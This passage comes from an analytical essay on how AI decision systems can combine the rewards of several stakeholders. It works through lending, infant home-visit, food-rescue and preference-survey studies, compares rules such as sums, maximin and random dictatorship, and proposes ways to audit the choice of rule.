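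The loan records also cover only the loans people got, so they don't show whether somebody who defaulted on $10,000 would have repaid $5,000. No choice of rewards can fill that gap. A forecast for the lower amount has to rely on borrowers who took smaller loans, and they may differ in ways the records don't capture. This matters most for the compromise functions, because they choose the middle action more often.

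### Home visits for infants

The second case study by Vineis and colleagues uses the home-visit data from the Infant Health and Development Program. There are only two actions, visits or no visits, and the outcome is a score instead of a category. The data describe each child and family with 25 features.

The researchers again wrote the rewards for all three parties. The healthcare provider's rewards rise with the child's improvement and fall with the cost of treatment. The policy maker's also rise with improvement, with extra weight for equity between demographic groups. The parent's are proportional to the child's score. One baseline maximises the total of all the scores, so it recommends visits for everyone.

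With these parties, the conflict is mostly about cost. Suppose visits would raise a child's score from 0.50 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cost the provider 0.15. To keep the example simple, let the policy maker's reward equal the score:

| Party | Visits | No visits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Policy maker | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Parent | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The sum and the product both favour the visits. Maximin rejects them because the provider would be the worst-off party, at 0.45. A rule meant to protect the disadvantaged therefore favours the institution over the child, for a difference of 0.05. The numbers are invented, but this can happen whenever an organisation's costs and a person's welfare are in the same matrix.

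Vineis and colleagues present this case as an illustration and don't say which rule is best. They emphasise that the framework lets a user see how each strategy spreads the benefits and burdens of treatment across groups of patients. To show this spread, they estimate each child's benefit from the visits.

The researchers used a version of the data that the statistician Jennifer Hill introduced in 2011 for testing methods of causal inference. It keeps the families' characteristics from the original experiment but replaces the test scores with simulated ones. This is useful for checking estimates, because the true effect of the visits is known for every child. But both the outcomes and the rewards are artificial, so the study can't show which compromise would have been best for the families.

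### A lender, its applicants and a social planner

Gupta and colleagues ask more narrowly how much a lender gives up when it pursues different kinds of fairness. Their German credit study uses 1,000 applications, each labeled by whether the applicant was creditworthy. A neural network estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and a policy turns that probability into a decision. The social planner judges each policy only by how well it treats men and women on average.

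An applicant's utility depends on the decision and on whether they would repay:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 10 | −5 |
| Loan refused | −1 | 0 |

A default hurts the borrower here, whereas in the loan matrix the applicant's reward didn't depend on what happened after the decision. These numbers come from earlier fairness research, not from asking applicants.

The planner can be Rawlsian, applying maximin to the two groups, or egalitarian, minimizing the gap between them. If one policy gives the groups 6 and 4 and another gives them 3 each, the Rawlsian planner prefers the first and the egalitarian planner prefers the second, even though the second is worse for both groups.

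The two aims explain the earlier figures for policies with separate rules for men and women. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian aim, but less than 75% when the egalitarian gap was fully closed. With one rule for both groups, the gap did not fully close unless the lender gave up a great deal of utility.

The groups' different repayment rates help to explain why equality caused such large losses. Suppose 80% of one group would repay and 60% of the other. If everybody gets a loan, the groups' average utilities are 7 and 4. Perfect forecasts would let the lender refuse only the defaulters, but the averages would still differ, at 8 and 6. If the lender can't raise the second group's average above 4, it can equalise the groups only by lowering the first group's average, for example by refusing about 38% of its members at random. Most of those people would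 have repaid, so the lender also loses the interest they would have paid.

The 98% figure depends heavily on what a default costs the lender, which Gupta and colleagues set at only 1% of the amount lent. On a two-year loan at 5% simple interest, the lender would gain 10% of the loan if the borrower repays and lose 1% if not, so it would profit on average from lending to anyone with more than a 9% chance of repaying. Under the utilities above, applicants are better off with the loan only if their chance is more than about 31%. The lender in this example would therefore profit from some loans that leave the borrower worse off, and refusing the riskiest applicants costs it very little.

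If the lender instead lost half of the loan on a default, it would want a repayment probability above 83%. It would then disagree with every applicant whose probability is between 31% and 83%, and helping the worse-off group would probably cost it much more than 2%. The German credit study is good evidence that two reasonable ideas of fairness can have very different costs, but weak evidence of what either would cost a real bank.

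The forecasts are another weakness. The network was right about 98% of the applicants it trained on but only 72% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training data. About 70% of applicants in the dataset are creditworthy, so a model that called everyone creditworthy would be right almost as often. Gupta and colleagues say their analysis assumes reasonably well-calibrated estimates, an assumption that is hard to rely on here.

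The researchers also compared two sets of policies. One offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and equality of opportunity, which requires that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group. The other offered the best trade-offs between the lender's utility and the planner's. Judged by those utilities, the first set covered only a small and often inferior part of the range. This supports modelling rewards explicitly, since optimising a measure of predictions may not produce the best results for the people affected.

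### When randomised policies did better

The same study compared strict cut-offs with policies in which the chance of a loan rises smoothly with the forecast. Using chance softens the cut-off for borderline applicants. Gupta and colleagues explain that it can also help with fairness, because randomly mixing two policies gives the lender the average of their utilities but can be fairer than their average.

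Suppose one cut-off gives the lender a reward of 90 and leaves men 2 points ahead, while another gives it 80 and leaves women 2 points ahead. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected reward is 85 and the expected gap between the groups is zero. There may be no single cut-off that achieves both. If the lender tosses the coin only once for all applicants, one group still ends up ahead. Tossing it separately for each applicant mostly avoids this, because the differences average out over many loans.

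From this, Gupta and colleagues derive conditions under which randomised policies should offer better trade-offs:

- **Egalitarian aim:** the lender gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses from a default.
- **Rawlsian aim:** the same is true, and the lender's interests also conflict with those of at least one group.

The proof shows rigorously that randomising helps when the best cut-offs form a curve that bends the wrong way, but the claim that a large gain from repayment makes the curve bend that way is mostly asserted. Still, an experiment on synthetic credit data fits the conditions well. When the gain from repayment was no larger than the loss from default, randomising didn't help. As the gain grew, randomising helped the egalitarian planner more and more, whether or not the lender's and applicants' interests conflicted. It helped the Rawlsian planner noticeably only when those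 interests conflicted.

Real lenders usually lose more from a default than they earn in interest from a good loan. On this evidence, randomising would help such lenders least.

The results for German credit are more mixed than the theory suggests. The next table shows how far the policies could move from a poor result toward an ideal one, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Aim and policy | Cut-offs, training data | Randomised, training data | Cut-offs, new applicants | Randomised, new applicants |
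|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, one rule for all | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Egalitarian, separate rules | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Rawlsian, one rule for all | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rawlsian, separate rules | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With one rule for everybody, randomising nearly doubled the egalitarian score on the training data but hardly changed it for new applicants. With separate rules for men and women, the improvement was larger for new applicants than in training. Some of this may be luck, because the table has no margins of error and a test set drawn from 1,000 applications is small. The Rawlsian scores barely changed, which agrees with the theory because the lender and the applicants in this study both do best when borrowers repay.

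On Home Credit, a much larger loan dataset with nearly 99,000 applicants, randomising raised a shared rule's egalitarian score on new applicants from 0.01 to 0.30. The German result for shared rules may therefore be unusually weak. This comparison matters most to lenders that can't legally use gender in their decisions, since they must apply the same rule to men and women.

The researchers also repeated the German study with a larger benefit for women who get a loan and repay it. The pattern stayed the same, which is reassuring, but they tested only one change to one party's numbers.

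### WeBuildAI and the food-rescue charity

The older *WeBuildAI* project (2019) came closer to real use, because the people whose preferences it combined had a stake in the decisions. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing a nearby pantry saves the volunteer a long drive, but a shelter across the city may need the food more.

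The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. They built a separate model of how each participant thought donations should be allocated. Each model ranked the possible recipients of a donation, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a list of recommendations.

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, who later reused the data, these models were based on the choices of nineteen participants, who each compared 45 pairs of possible recipients. Each recipient was described by seven features, including the organisation's size, local poverty and income, access to food, travel distance, and how much the organisation had received before.

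The participants also said how much each group's votes should count, and on average they gave the charity's staff the largest share. In most of the other experiments, the researchers chose the weights, often treating everybody equally without comment. The parties may not be the right people to set the weights either, since each group might favour itself, but here the people affected could at least see the choice and take part in it.

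A large share of the votes doesn't guarantee a group its first choice under a Borda count. Suppose there are three recipients, and the groups rank them as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Donors | School | Shelter | Pantry |

If the staff have half the weight and the other two groups share the rest equally, the school wins because nobody ranks it last. The staff get the pantry only if they have more than 60% of the weight. As with the loan weights, how much influence a group gets from its share of the weight depends on the rule.

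In tests on past donations, the combined model assigned food to needier areas than the charity had, without making volunteers travel further. Participants generally felt that their models represented their views. The project also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions, which may have helped the charity as much as the algorithm did.

WeBuildAI shows that people without technical training can help build a compromise function and understand what it does. It doesn't show that the Borda count was the best rule, and 19 people are too few to represent everyone who gives, carries or receives the food. The Borda count also discards how strongly each participant feels, although the individual models contain some of that information.

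### Who gains and who loses with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues used that information. They took the 19 participants' answers and three other collections of real choices: which of two patients should get a kidney, which of two language-model responses is better, and which group of characters to save in a trolley problem. For each person, they estimated how much weight that person gives to each feature of the options. They then calculated how satisfied everybody would be if an AI system made the same kinds of choices under different rules:

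- choosing the option with the highest total reward
- training one model on everybody's pooled answers
- random dictatorship
- choosing the highest total while keeping every person above a minimum

The zero point is again a random choice, so a person below zero would do better if the system tossed a coin every time.

The rules differ in a small example where a system has to answer two questions for Dana, Eli and Fay. On the first question, Dana prefers answer A by 4 points and Eli prefers it by 3, while Fay prefers B by 2. On the second, Dana and Fay each prefer A by 1 point and Eli prefers B by 1. If the system always gives the answer a person prefers instead of tossing a coin, that person gains half the point difference between the two answers.

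| Rule | Dana | Eli | Fay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 2.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 3.00 |
| Highest total with nobody below zero | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.75 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

Answering A both times gives the highest total but leaves Fay worse off than a coin toss would. To bring Fay up to zero, the system has to answer B to the first question a quarter of the time. Fay then gains 0.50, but Dana and Eli lose a combined 1.75. Random dictatorship treats the three more evenly but still leaves Fay below zero. The table has no separate row for training on pooled answers because that method matches random dictatorship on average when the answers contain no mistakes.

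The language-model data, from 2,387 people, show the same pattern on a larger scale. Satisfaction varied widely under the first three rules, and each of them left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. A minimum for each person removed the worst results but lowered the average, and a stricter minimum lowered it further. Most of this drop in the average came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

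Whether such a minimum is worth the loss it causes depends partly on who those people are. They might belong to a minority whose needs a system should respect, or the model might have estimated their preferences badly. The average person in the language-model data made only 57 comparisons, which is not many for estimating 15 weights. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's answers into two random halves and used each half to estimate how each person's participation affected the others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. In the kidney data, which had far more answers from each person, the correlation was 0.90. A developer who wants to protect individuals in this way should therefore first collect enough answers from each of them, because otherwise the system may make everyone worse off to satisfy preferences that it has estimated wrongly.

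### How much did random dictatorship cost?

In theory, random dictatorship can lose nearly all the possible benefit. With real preferences, its losses were much smaller but varied a lot. The next table also shows how large the majority was on an average question and how often the estimated preferences correctly predicted choices the researchers had held back.

| Choices | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions | Average majority | Loss compared with the highest total |
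|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 71% | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship lost less benefit when people agreed more. This is expected, since it hardly matters whom the system follows if most people would choose the same option. But with only four datasets, the pattern is suggestive at best. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited, which is fair compared with the worst case but generous for the trolley problems, where the rule lost more than two-fifths of the benefit.

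Wojtowicz and colleagues report that people in the food-donation data mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much each one mattered. For example, if two volunteers both prefer poorer areas and shorter journeys, but one cares mainly about poverty and the other mainly about distance, they will disagree about distant shelters in poor neighbourhoods. Disagreements like this may explain why the average majority was smaller for food donations than for language-model responses, even though people disagreed more about which features of a response were good.

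Some people may appear to care less than others only because they answer less consistently, as with the erratic loan applicant. This affects choosing the option with the highest total more than it affects random dictatorship, because the total gives more weight to people who answer consistently.

The trolley result is the least reliable. The estimated preferences predicted only 60% of the held-back choices, when guessing would get 50%. The predictions were also overconfident. They scored 1.005 on a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes, where lower is better, while giving every option a 50% chance would score about 0.69. Such errors make people appear to disagree more than they do, so the true loss from random dictatorship in trolley problems is probably below 41.8%.

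The main analysis also assumes that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same, so that a kidney patient's tenth extra year of life counts as much as the first, but this assumption turned out to matter little. Allowing the value to rise or fall improved the kidney predictions slightly, to 89.1%. A system that chose using the simpler assumption would lose only about 1% of the benefit in the kidney data and at most 4% in the other datasets. People's inconsistency also limits how good the predictions can be. When the kidney survey repeated a question, respondents changed their answer 6.9% of the time.

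A more basic limit is that these numbers measure the welfare of the people who stated preferences, who may not be the people the decision affects. For language-model responses, the person who chooses could also be the person who reads the answer, so it is reasonable to count a bad choice as a loss to them. In the kidney data, a person who is "worse off than a coin toss" is a survey respondent whose opinion about patients didn't prevail. The patient who goes without a kidney appears only as one of the two options, described by elderly dependants, obesity, hours of work, years of waiting and years of life to be gained.

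## Who should choose the rule, and how can the choice be checked?

Different rules give different answers for the same loan, so somebody has to choose one. That person may have more influence over the decisions than any of the parties.

### The composite score

Vineis and colleagues choose a rule with a composite score. The user first picks some measures, such as profit and demographic parity, and the program calculates how each candidate rule performs on past cases. It then rescales each measure so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and adds up the results using weights that the user sets:

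score of a rule = Σₕ wₕ × (its result on measure *h* − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

The rule with the highest score then decides every new application.

The composite score is the range-scaled sum again, with measures in place of parties and rules in place of actions. So a lender who adopts maximin because it had the highest composite score has used a sum to choose it. The applicant's rewards affect the choice only if one of the measures reflects them.

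In the lending study, weighting accuracy, profit, loss and parity equally would put three-quarters of the total weight on how well decisions match repayment, which matters mostly to the bank. The candidates also include strategies that serve a single party, so with enough weight on profit, the bank's preferred strategy could score highest and the system would not use a compromise function.

The score also depends on which rules are compared. Suppose a lender compares three rules, P, Q and Z, giving profit and parity equal weight, and then adds a fourth, W, which has very poor parity. The figures are invented, and higher is better on both measures.

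| Rule | Profit | Parity | Score without W | Score with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.885 |
| Q | 70 | 65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Z | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.31 |
| W | 70 | 0 | – | 0.25 |

Adding W makes P the winner, although W comes last. Q scores 10 points lower than P on profit and 15 points higher on parity. Adding W widens the range of parity results, so those 15 points fall from 60% of the range to 23%, while the 10 points of profit remain half the range of profit results. Q then wins only if profit has less than about 32% of the weight, down from about 55% without W.

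Removing any rule that is worse than another on both measures would exclude Z, but it wouldn't exclude W if W's profit were 81. In the example as it stands, removing every inefficient rule leaves P and Q tied at 0.50, so it doesn't settle the choice between them. It is better to fix the endpoints in advance, as with the parties' own scales. If both measures run from 0 to 100, Q beats P by 0.675 to 0.65, whichever other rules are on the list.

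### Agreeing before anyone knows their position

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) attribute this disagreement to the philosophers' method. They argue that a philosopher working alone can't predict how people with different lives and values would settle the question in discussion, so it is better to have real groups discuss it in a laboratory.

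Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked groups to agree unanimously on how to distribute income before anyone knew which income they would get. A group could choose to maximise the lowest income, which Rawls predicted, or the average, which Harsanyi predicted. It could also choose a mixture, such as the highest average that guarantees everyone a minimum.

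The blog post *Rawls Part III* (2003) tallies the choices of 83 groups. Ten chose to maximise the average income and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. The other 72 accepted a lower minimum in return for a higher average, but didn't maximise the average. According to the post, students in India gave similar answers.

Under a guaranteed minimum, the loan officer excludes any action that leaves a party below the minimum, then picks the remaining action with the highest sum. If the minimum is 0.30 or less, the officer grants the full loan. Above 0.30 and up to 0.45, only the lower amount qualifies. Above 0.45 nothing qualifies, so the rule needs a fallback. The experiments therefore support a type of rule, but the decision depends on the minimum chosen.

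These results may also not apply to lending. The groups were dividing money, and people may want a guaranteed income simply as insurance against bad luck. There is also no real uncertainty about whether a bank will become a loan applicant, but its owners, depositors and borrowers could take part in such an exercise, since many people will be more than one of these in their lives.

People who choose a rule without knowing how it will affect them may also come to dislike it once they find out. Frohlich and Oppenheimer raise this worry about taxation, because people who agreed to redistribution may feel differently when they see what they have earned and what they owe. A bank might likewise accept a rule in principle and object to it after a year of losses.

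### Voting on rules

The parties could vote on the rules instead. If they already know the case, this amounts to voting on the actions. For the original loan, the bank would vote for maximin over the sum, because maximin leads to the lower amount and the sum leads to the full loan. The applicant and the regulator would vote for the sum. In the van buyer's case, voting on three rules that lead to three different actions would produce the same majority cycle as voting on the actions.

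Voting makes more sense if one rule will cover many future cases and nobody knows exactly what they will be. The bank still has an advantage because it can test each rule on thousands of old applications before it votes, while most applicants have only their own application to go on. Giving applicants' representatives the same data and an analyst would reduce this advantage, and seems at least as important as how the votes are counted.

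### Inferring the rule from past decisions

An organisation may already follow a rule it has never written down. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues try to recover such a rule from past decisions. One of their examples is public health officials deciding whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, who had to weigh the interests of medically vulnerable people against those of pupils and parents.

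The method assumes that the decision-maker was maximising a weighted power mean, a family that includes the sum, the product and maximin. It looks for the parameter *p* and the party weights that best explain which options the decision-maker preferred. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties, *d*. If they are unknown, it grows roughly as *d* log *d*. Random mistakes increase this number, in theory by a factor of about four if a quarter of the recorded comparisons are wrong.

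A single decision is weak evidence of the rule behind it. Suppose a loan officer chose the lower amount for the original applicant. An officer who weights the parties equally but strongly dislikes inequality, with *p* below about −0.53, would make that choice, and so would one who adds up the rewards with 65% of the weight on the bank.

A second case can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the bank and the applicant swap positions, so that one action gives the bank 1.00, the applicant 0.30 and the regulator 0.65, while another gives them 0.60, 0.45 and 0.60 respectively. The officer who dislikes inequality now chooses the second action, which is worse for the bank, while the officer who favours the bank chooses the first.

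Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on the food-rescue data from WeBuildAI, using the estimated preferences of 18 stakeholders. They invented a welfare function, generated noisy judgements from it rather than using the charity's real decisions, and checked whether the method could recover the function. It generally came closer with more data and less noise. Unfortunately, *p* was harder to estimate when it was negative, and negative values give the most protection to the worst-off. The test shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not that real officials follow a power mean.

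*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes a welfare function for decisions such as allocating ventilators, in which aversion to inequality rises when overall welfare is low. The function scores an option by its lowest weighted sum over a set of possible weights. Allowing every possible weighting gives maximin, and allowing only one gives an ordinary weighted sum. In the loan example, suppose the set includes every weighting that gives each party at least some minimum share. The full loan scores higher if that minimum is above 20%, and the lower amount scores higher if it is below. In the proposed function, the set of weights changes with the level of welfare, so a single fitted value of *p* could misdescribe an official whose aversion to inequality also depends on welfare.

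The more serious objection is that past decisions may have been unfair. If a bank spent years undervaluing some applicants' interests, the fitted weights will reproduce that. The method is therefore more useful for finding out what an organisation has been doing than for deciding what it should do next. For example, if a bank says it treats applicants and shareholders equally, a fitted weight of 10% for applicants would be evidence that it has not been doing so.

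### Asking the public how much equality matters

A public authority could instead ask people how to weigh gains to the badly off against gains to the well off. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults to value one-point gains in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the value of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents then gave a value to each later step. The median value was 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 60 for a rise from 7 to 8, and 49 for a rise from 9 to 10.

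These answers imply an inequality aversion of about 0.48, so *p* is about 0.52 and social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction. With this value of *p*, the rule selects the full loan amount.

However, many people struggled with the question. Among the 21% who said it made no sense to them at all, estimated inequality aversion was −0.10, which slightly favours the better-off. Among the 27% who said it made complete sense, the estimate was 0.61. Layard and Oparina therefore think the overall figure may understate how much the public cares about equality.

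How people are asked matters even more. They compare their direct survey results with a study by Crispin Cooper and co-authors, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising it from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in the direct survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the gambles. In the power-mean family, the gamble figures correspond to an inequality aversion of roughly 1.8 or more. The loan decision changes at about 1.53, so the direct survey supports the full loan and the gambles support the lower amount.

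An authority that commissions only one survey could easily mistake the effect of the survey's wording for what the public wants. It would be safer to use both methods and treat the range between their results as unsettled.

### Needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, found strong evidence that people do not want one formula for every case, contrary to what the surveys above assume. They asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who care only about getting a certain vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

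Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados produces the largest total, with 1,200 milligrams of vitamins for Jones and 600 for Smith. Only 2% of respondents chose this, while 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. When Smith's body could extract only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82% again gave both people equal amounts of vitamins, which meant giving Smith four more grapefruit. At 9.1 milligrams per fruit, only 38% did so, perhaps because it would have left Jones with just two grapefruit.

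Other respondents saw the same numbers presented as tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and hated avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either.

| What differs | Smith's figure | Respondents | Chose equal benefits | Chose the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 mg | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Needs | 20 mg | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Needs | 9.1 mg | 52 | 38% | 12% |
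| Tastes | $0.50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Tastes | $0.20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

Most people gave Smith more fruit to compensate when his body used it less efficiently, but few did when he merely enjoyed it less. Bar-Hillel (1992) describes the same contrast in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* and adds that only a minority want to divide goods in proportion to people's beliefs about them.

In the belief version, Jones and Smith disagreed about how much vitamin the fruits contained, and nobody knew who was right. About a third of the 145 respondents split both fruits equally, while 51% chose the division that each man would believe gave him 800 milligrams. This case resembles that of parties with different forecasts, and people seem as divided about it as theorists are.

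People can answer two questions about needs differently even when the possible benefits are identical. In another version, Jones needed a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and he could use it only if he also got some of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needed only the second vitamin. The achievable pairs of benefits were the same as in the original question, but support for equal benefits fell from 82% to 37%, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. That choice gives each man six avocados, the only fruit they both need, which may be why it looked fair.

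Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance exam. They may have treated it as a maths problem, and they had nothing at stake. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got almost the same answers to the original question from economists in Israel and the United States.

These results are a problem for every compromise function, because the reward matrix doesn't record why a reward is high or low. The applicant's 0.10 for refusal could mean that they need the van to earn a living or that they badly wanted a sports car. Most people would probably treat those two applicants differently, but the sum, the product and maximin give the same result for both. A designer who wants the rule to match public judgement would have to separate needs from wishes when setting the rewards, which Yaari and Bar-Hillel point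 out is often hard.

### Consultation without power

All of these methods ask people for their views, but asking doesn't give those people any control. Vineis and colleagues cite a paper by Mona Sloane and co-authors, who warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to make its plans look legitimate. They also cite Jonne Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés, who want stakeholders to have continuing power over how a system is monitored and changed, instead of a role only in its design.

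The criticism applies fairly strongly to compromise functions. A bank could interview hundreds of applicants, fit a careful reward model, and then set the composite score's weights on its own. A model of an applicant's preferences can't object, bring new evidence or refuse to take part, so Vineis and colleagues describe their framework more accurately when they say it simulates participation than when they say it puts participation into the decision process itself.

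The best reply is that explicit rules can at least be inspected. A loan officer who says "we considered everyone's interests" is hard to argue with. If the bank has written down that the applicant's interests get 13% of the weight, a consumer group can quote the figure and demand a different one. This is an advantage only if outsiders can see the numbers and somebody has to respond to their objections. Applicants' representatives would need the right to propose a missing action or party, to have the weights reviewed, and to appeal to someone other than the bank.

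### A check an auditor could run

An auditor doesn't have to know which rule is right to find out how much the choice matters. The procedure needs only the reward matrix and a few lines of code:

1. Publish the matrix, with the source of each party's rewards, the scale and the disagreement point.
2. Run every plausible rule on it.
3. Report each party's loss, meaning how far its reward falls below what its best action would have given it.
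4. Vary the weights and find the points where the decision changes.

For the original loan, the second and third steps give:

| Decision | Rules that select it | Bank's loss | Applicant's loss | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Sum, product, distance to the ideal | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower amount | Maximin, Kalai–Smorodinsky from zero | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Refuse | Nash product measured from refusal | 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

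The fourth step gives the switching points found earlier for the bank's weight. If a bank refused this applicant and said it had followed a compromise function, it would have to defend either a weight above 70% for itself in the sum or a rule that gives it a veto.

The losses are similar to what Forster and colleagues call fairness regret, the gap between a stakeholder's ideal result and the one it gets. The losses shouldn't replace the rewards, because anyone who looks for the smallest losses is already applying an ideal-point rule.

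One application is weak evidence, so the auditor should repeat this for a large sample. If the rules agree on 900 of 1,000 applications, the choice of rule affects only the other 100, and the auditor can check who loses in those cases. A party that loses a little each time may have made a reasonable compromise, but if the chosen rule goes against applicants in 95 of the 100, the bank should have to explain why it chose that rule. Similarly, the auditor can test the composite score by removing one candidate rule at a time and checking whether the winner changes. In the earlier example, this would have immediately revealed the effect of W.

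Some systems have no written rule, because a neural network has learned how to combine the parties' preferences. An and Du suggest using the axioms of social choice theory as a vocabulary for auditing such systems. For instance, an auditor can swap two parties' rewards and check that the decision stays the same, as it should if the system treats them alike. The auditor can also raise everyone's reward for the chosen action, which should never make the system abandon it.

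Testing for profitable lies is harder. An and Du report that a weak search can underestimate how much someone could gain by lying, so a system may pass the test and still reward dishonesty. A failed test is strong evidence of a problem, but how much a pass shows depends on how thorough the search was.

Publishing every matrix would also reveal private information about applicants, and could show the bank which misstatements would benefit it. A sensible arrangement is to show each applicant their own matrix, give the auditor every matrix, and publish only the totals. The auditor should also try adding parties and actions, because the procedure won't otherwise reveal what the designer left out.

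### Seeing the options before choosing

With a composite score, people choose the weights before they see the result. Gupta and colleagues propose the reverse, which they call "first-see-then-design". The program finds all the Pareto-efficient policies, then the stakeholders look at the whole set and choose together.

In the earlier example, the stakeholders would see only P and Q, since Z and W are worse than Q on at least one measure and better on neither. Adding W would not change the options they see. They would have to decide whether 15 points of parity are worth 10 points of profit, a much clearer question than whether parity should have a weight of 0.5.

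They might also find options that a weighted sum can never select. Suppose another rule, R, scores 74 on profit and 56 on parity. R is efficient, because P has worse parity and Q has lower profit. But R never wins under any weights, because either P or Q always has a higher weighted sum. People who want a compromise might still prefer R, especially if they dislike choosing between P and Q at random.

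Seeing the options first wouldn't remove every hidden choice, because somebody would still have to decide what the chart's axes measure. In the German credit results, the amount given up for fairness depended heavily on how fairness was defined. With two aims the options fit on a simple chart, but with five or six most people would need help to understand them. Policies that look efficient on past data may also do worse on new applicants.

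Gupta and colleagues also don't say who decides if the stakeholders can't agree. In practice the lender usually would, because it runs the system and can keep its current policy during a dispute. This may be acceptable for an ordinary commercial loan, within legal limits. But if the system is meant to protect people from the organisation that runs it, a regulator or another public body should choose from the efficient set, give its reasons, and set a date to review the choice.
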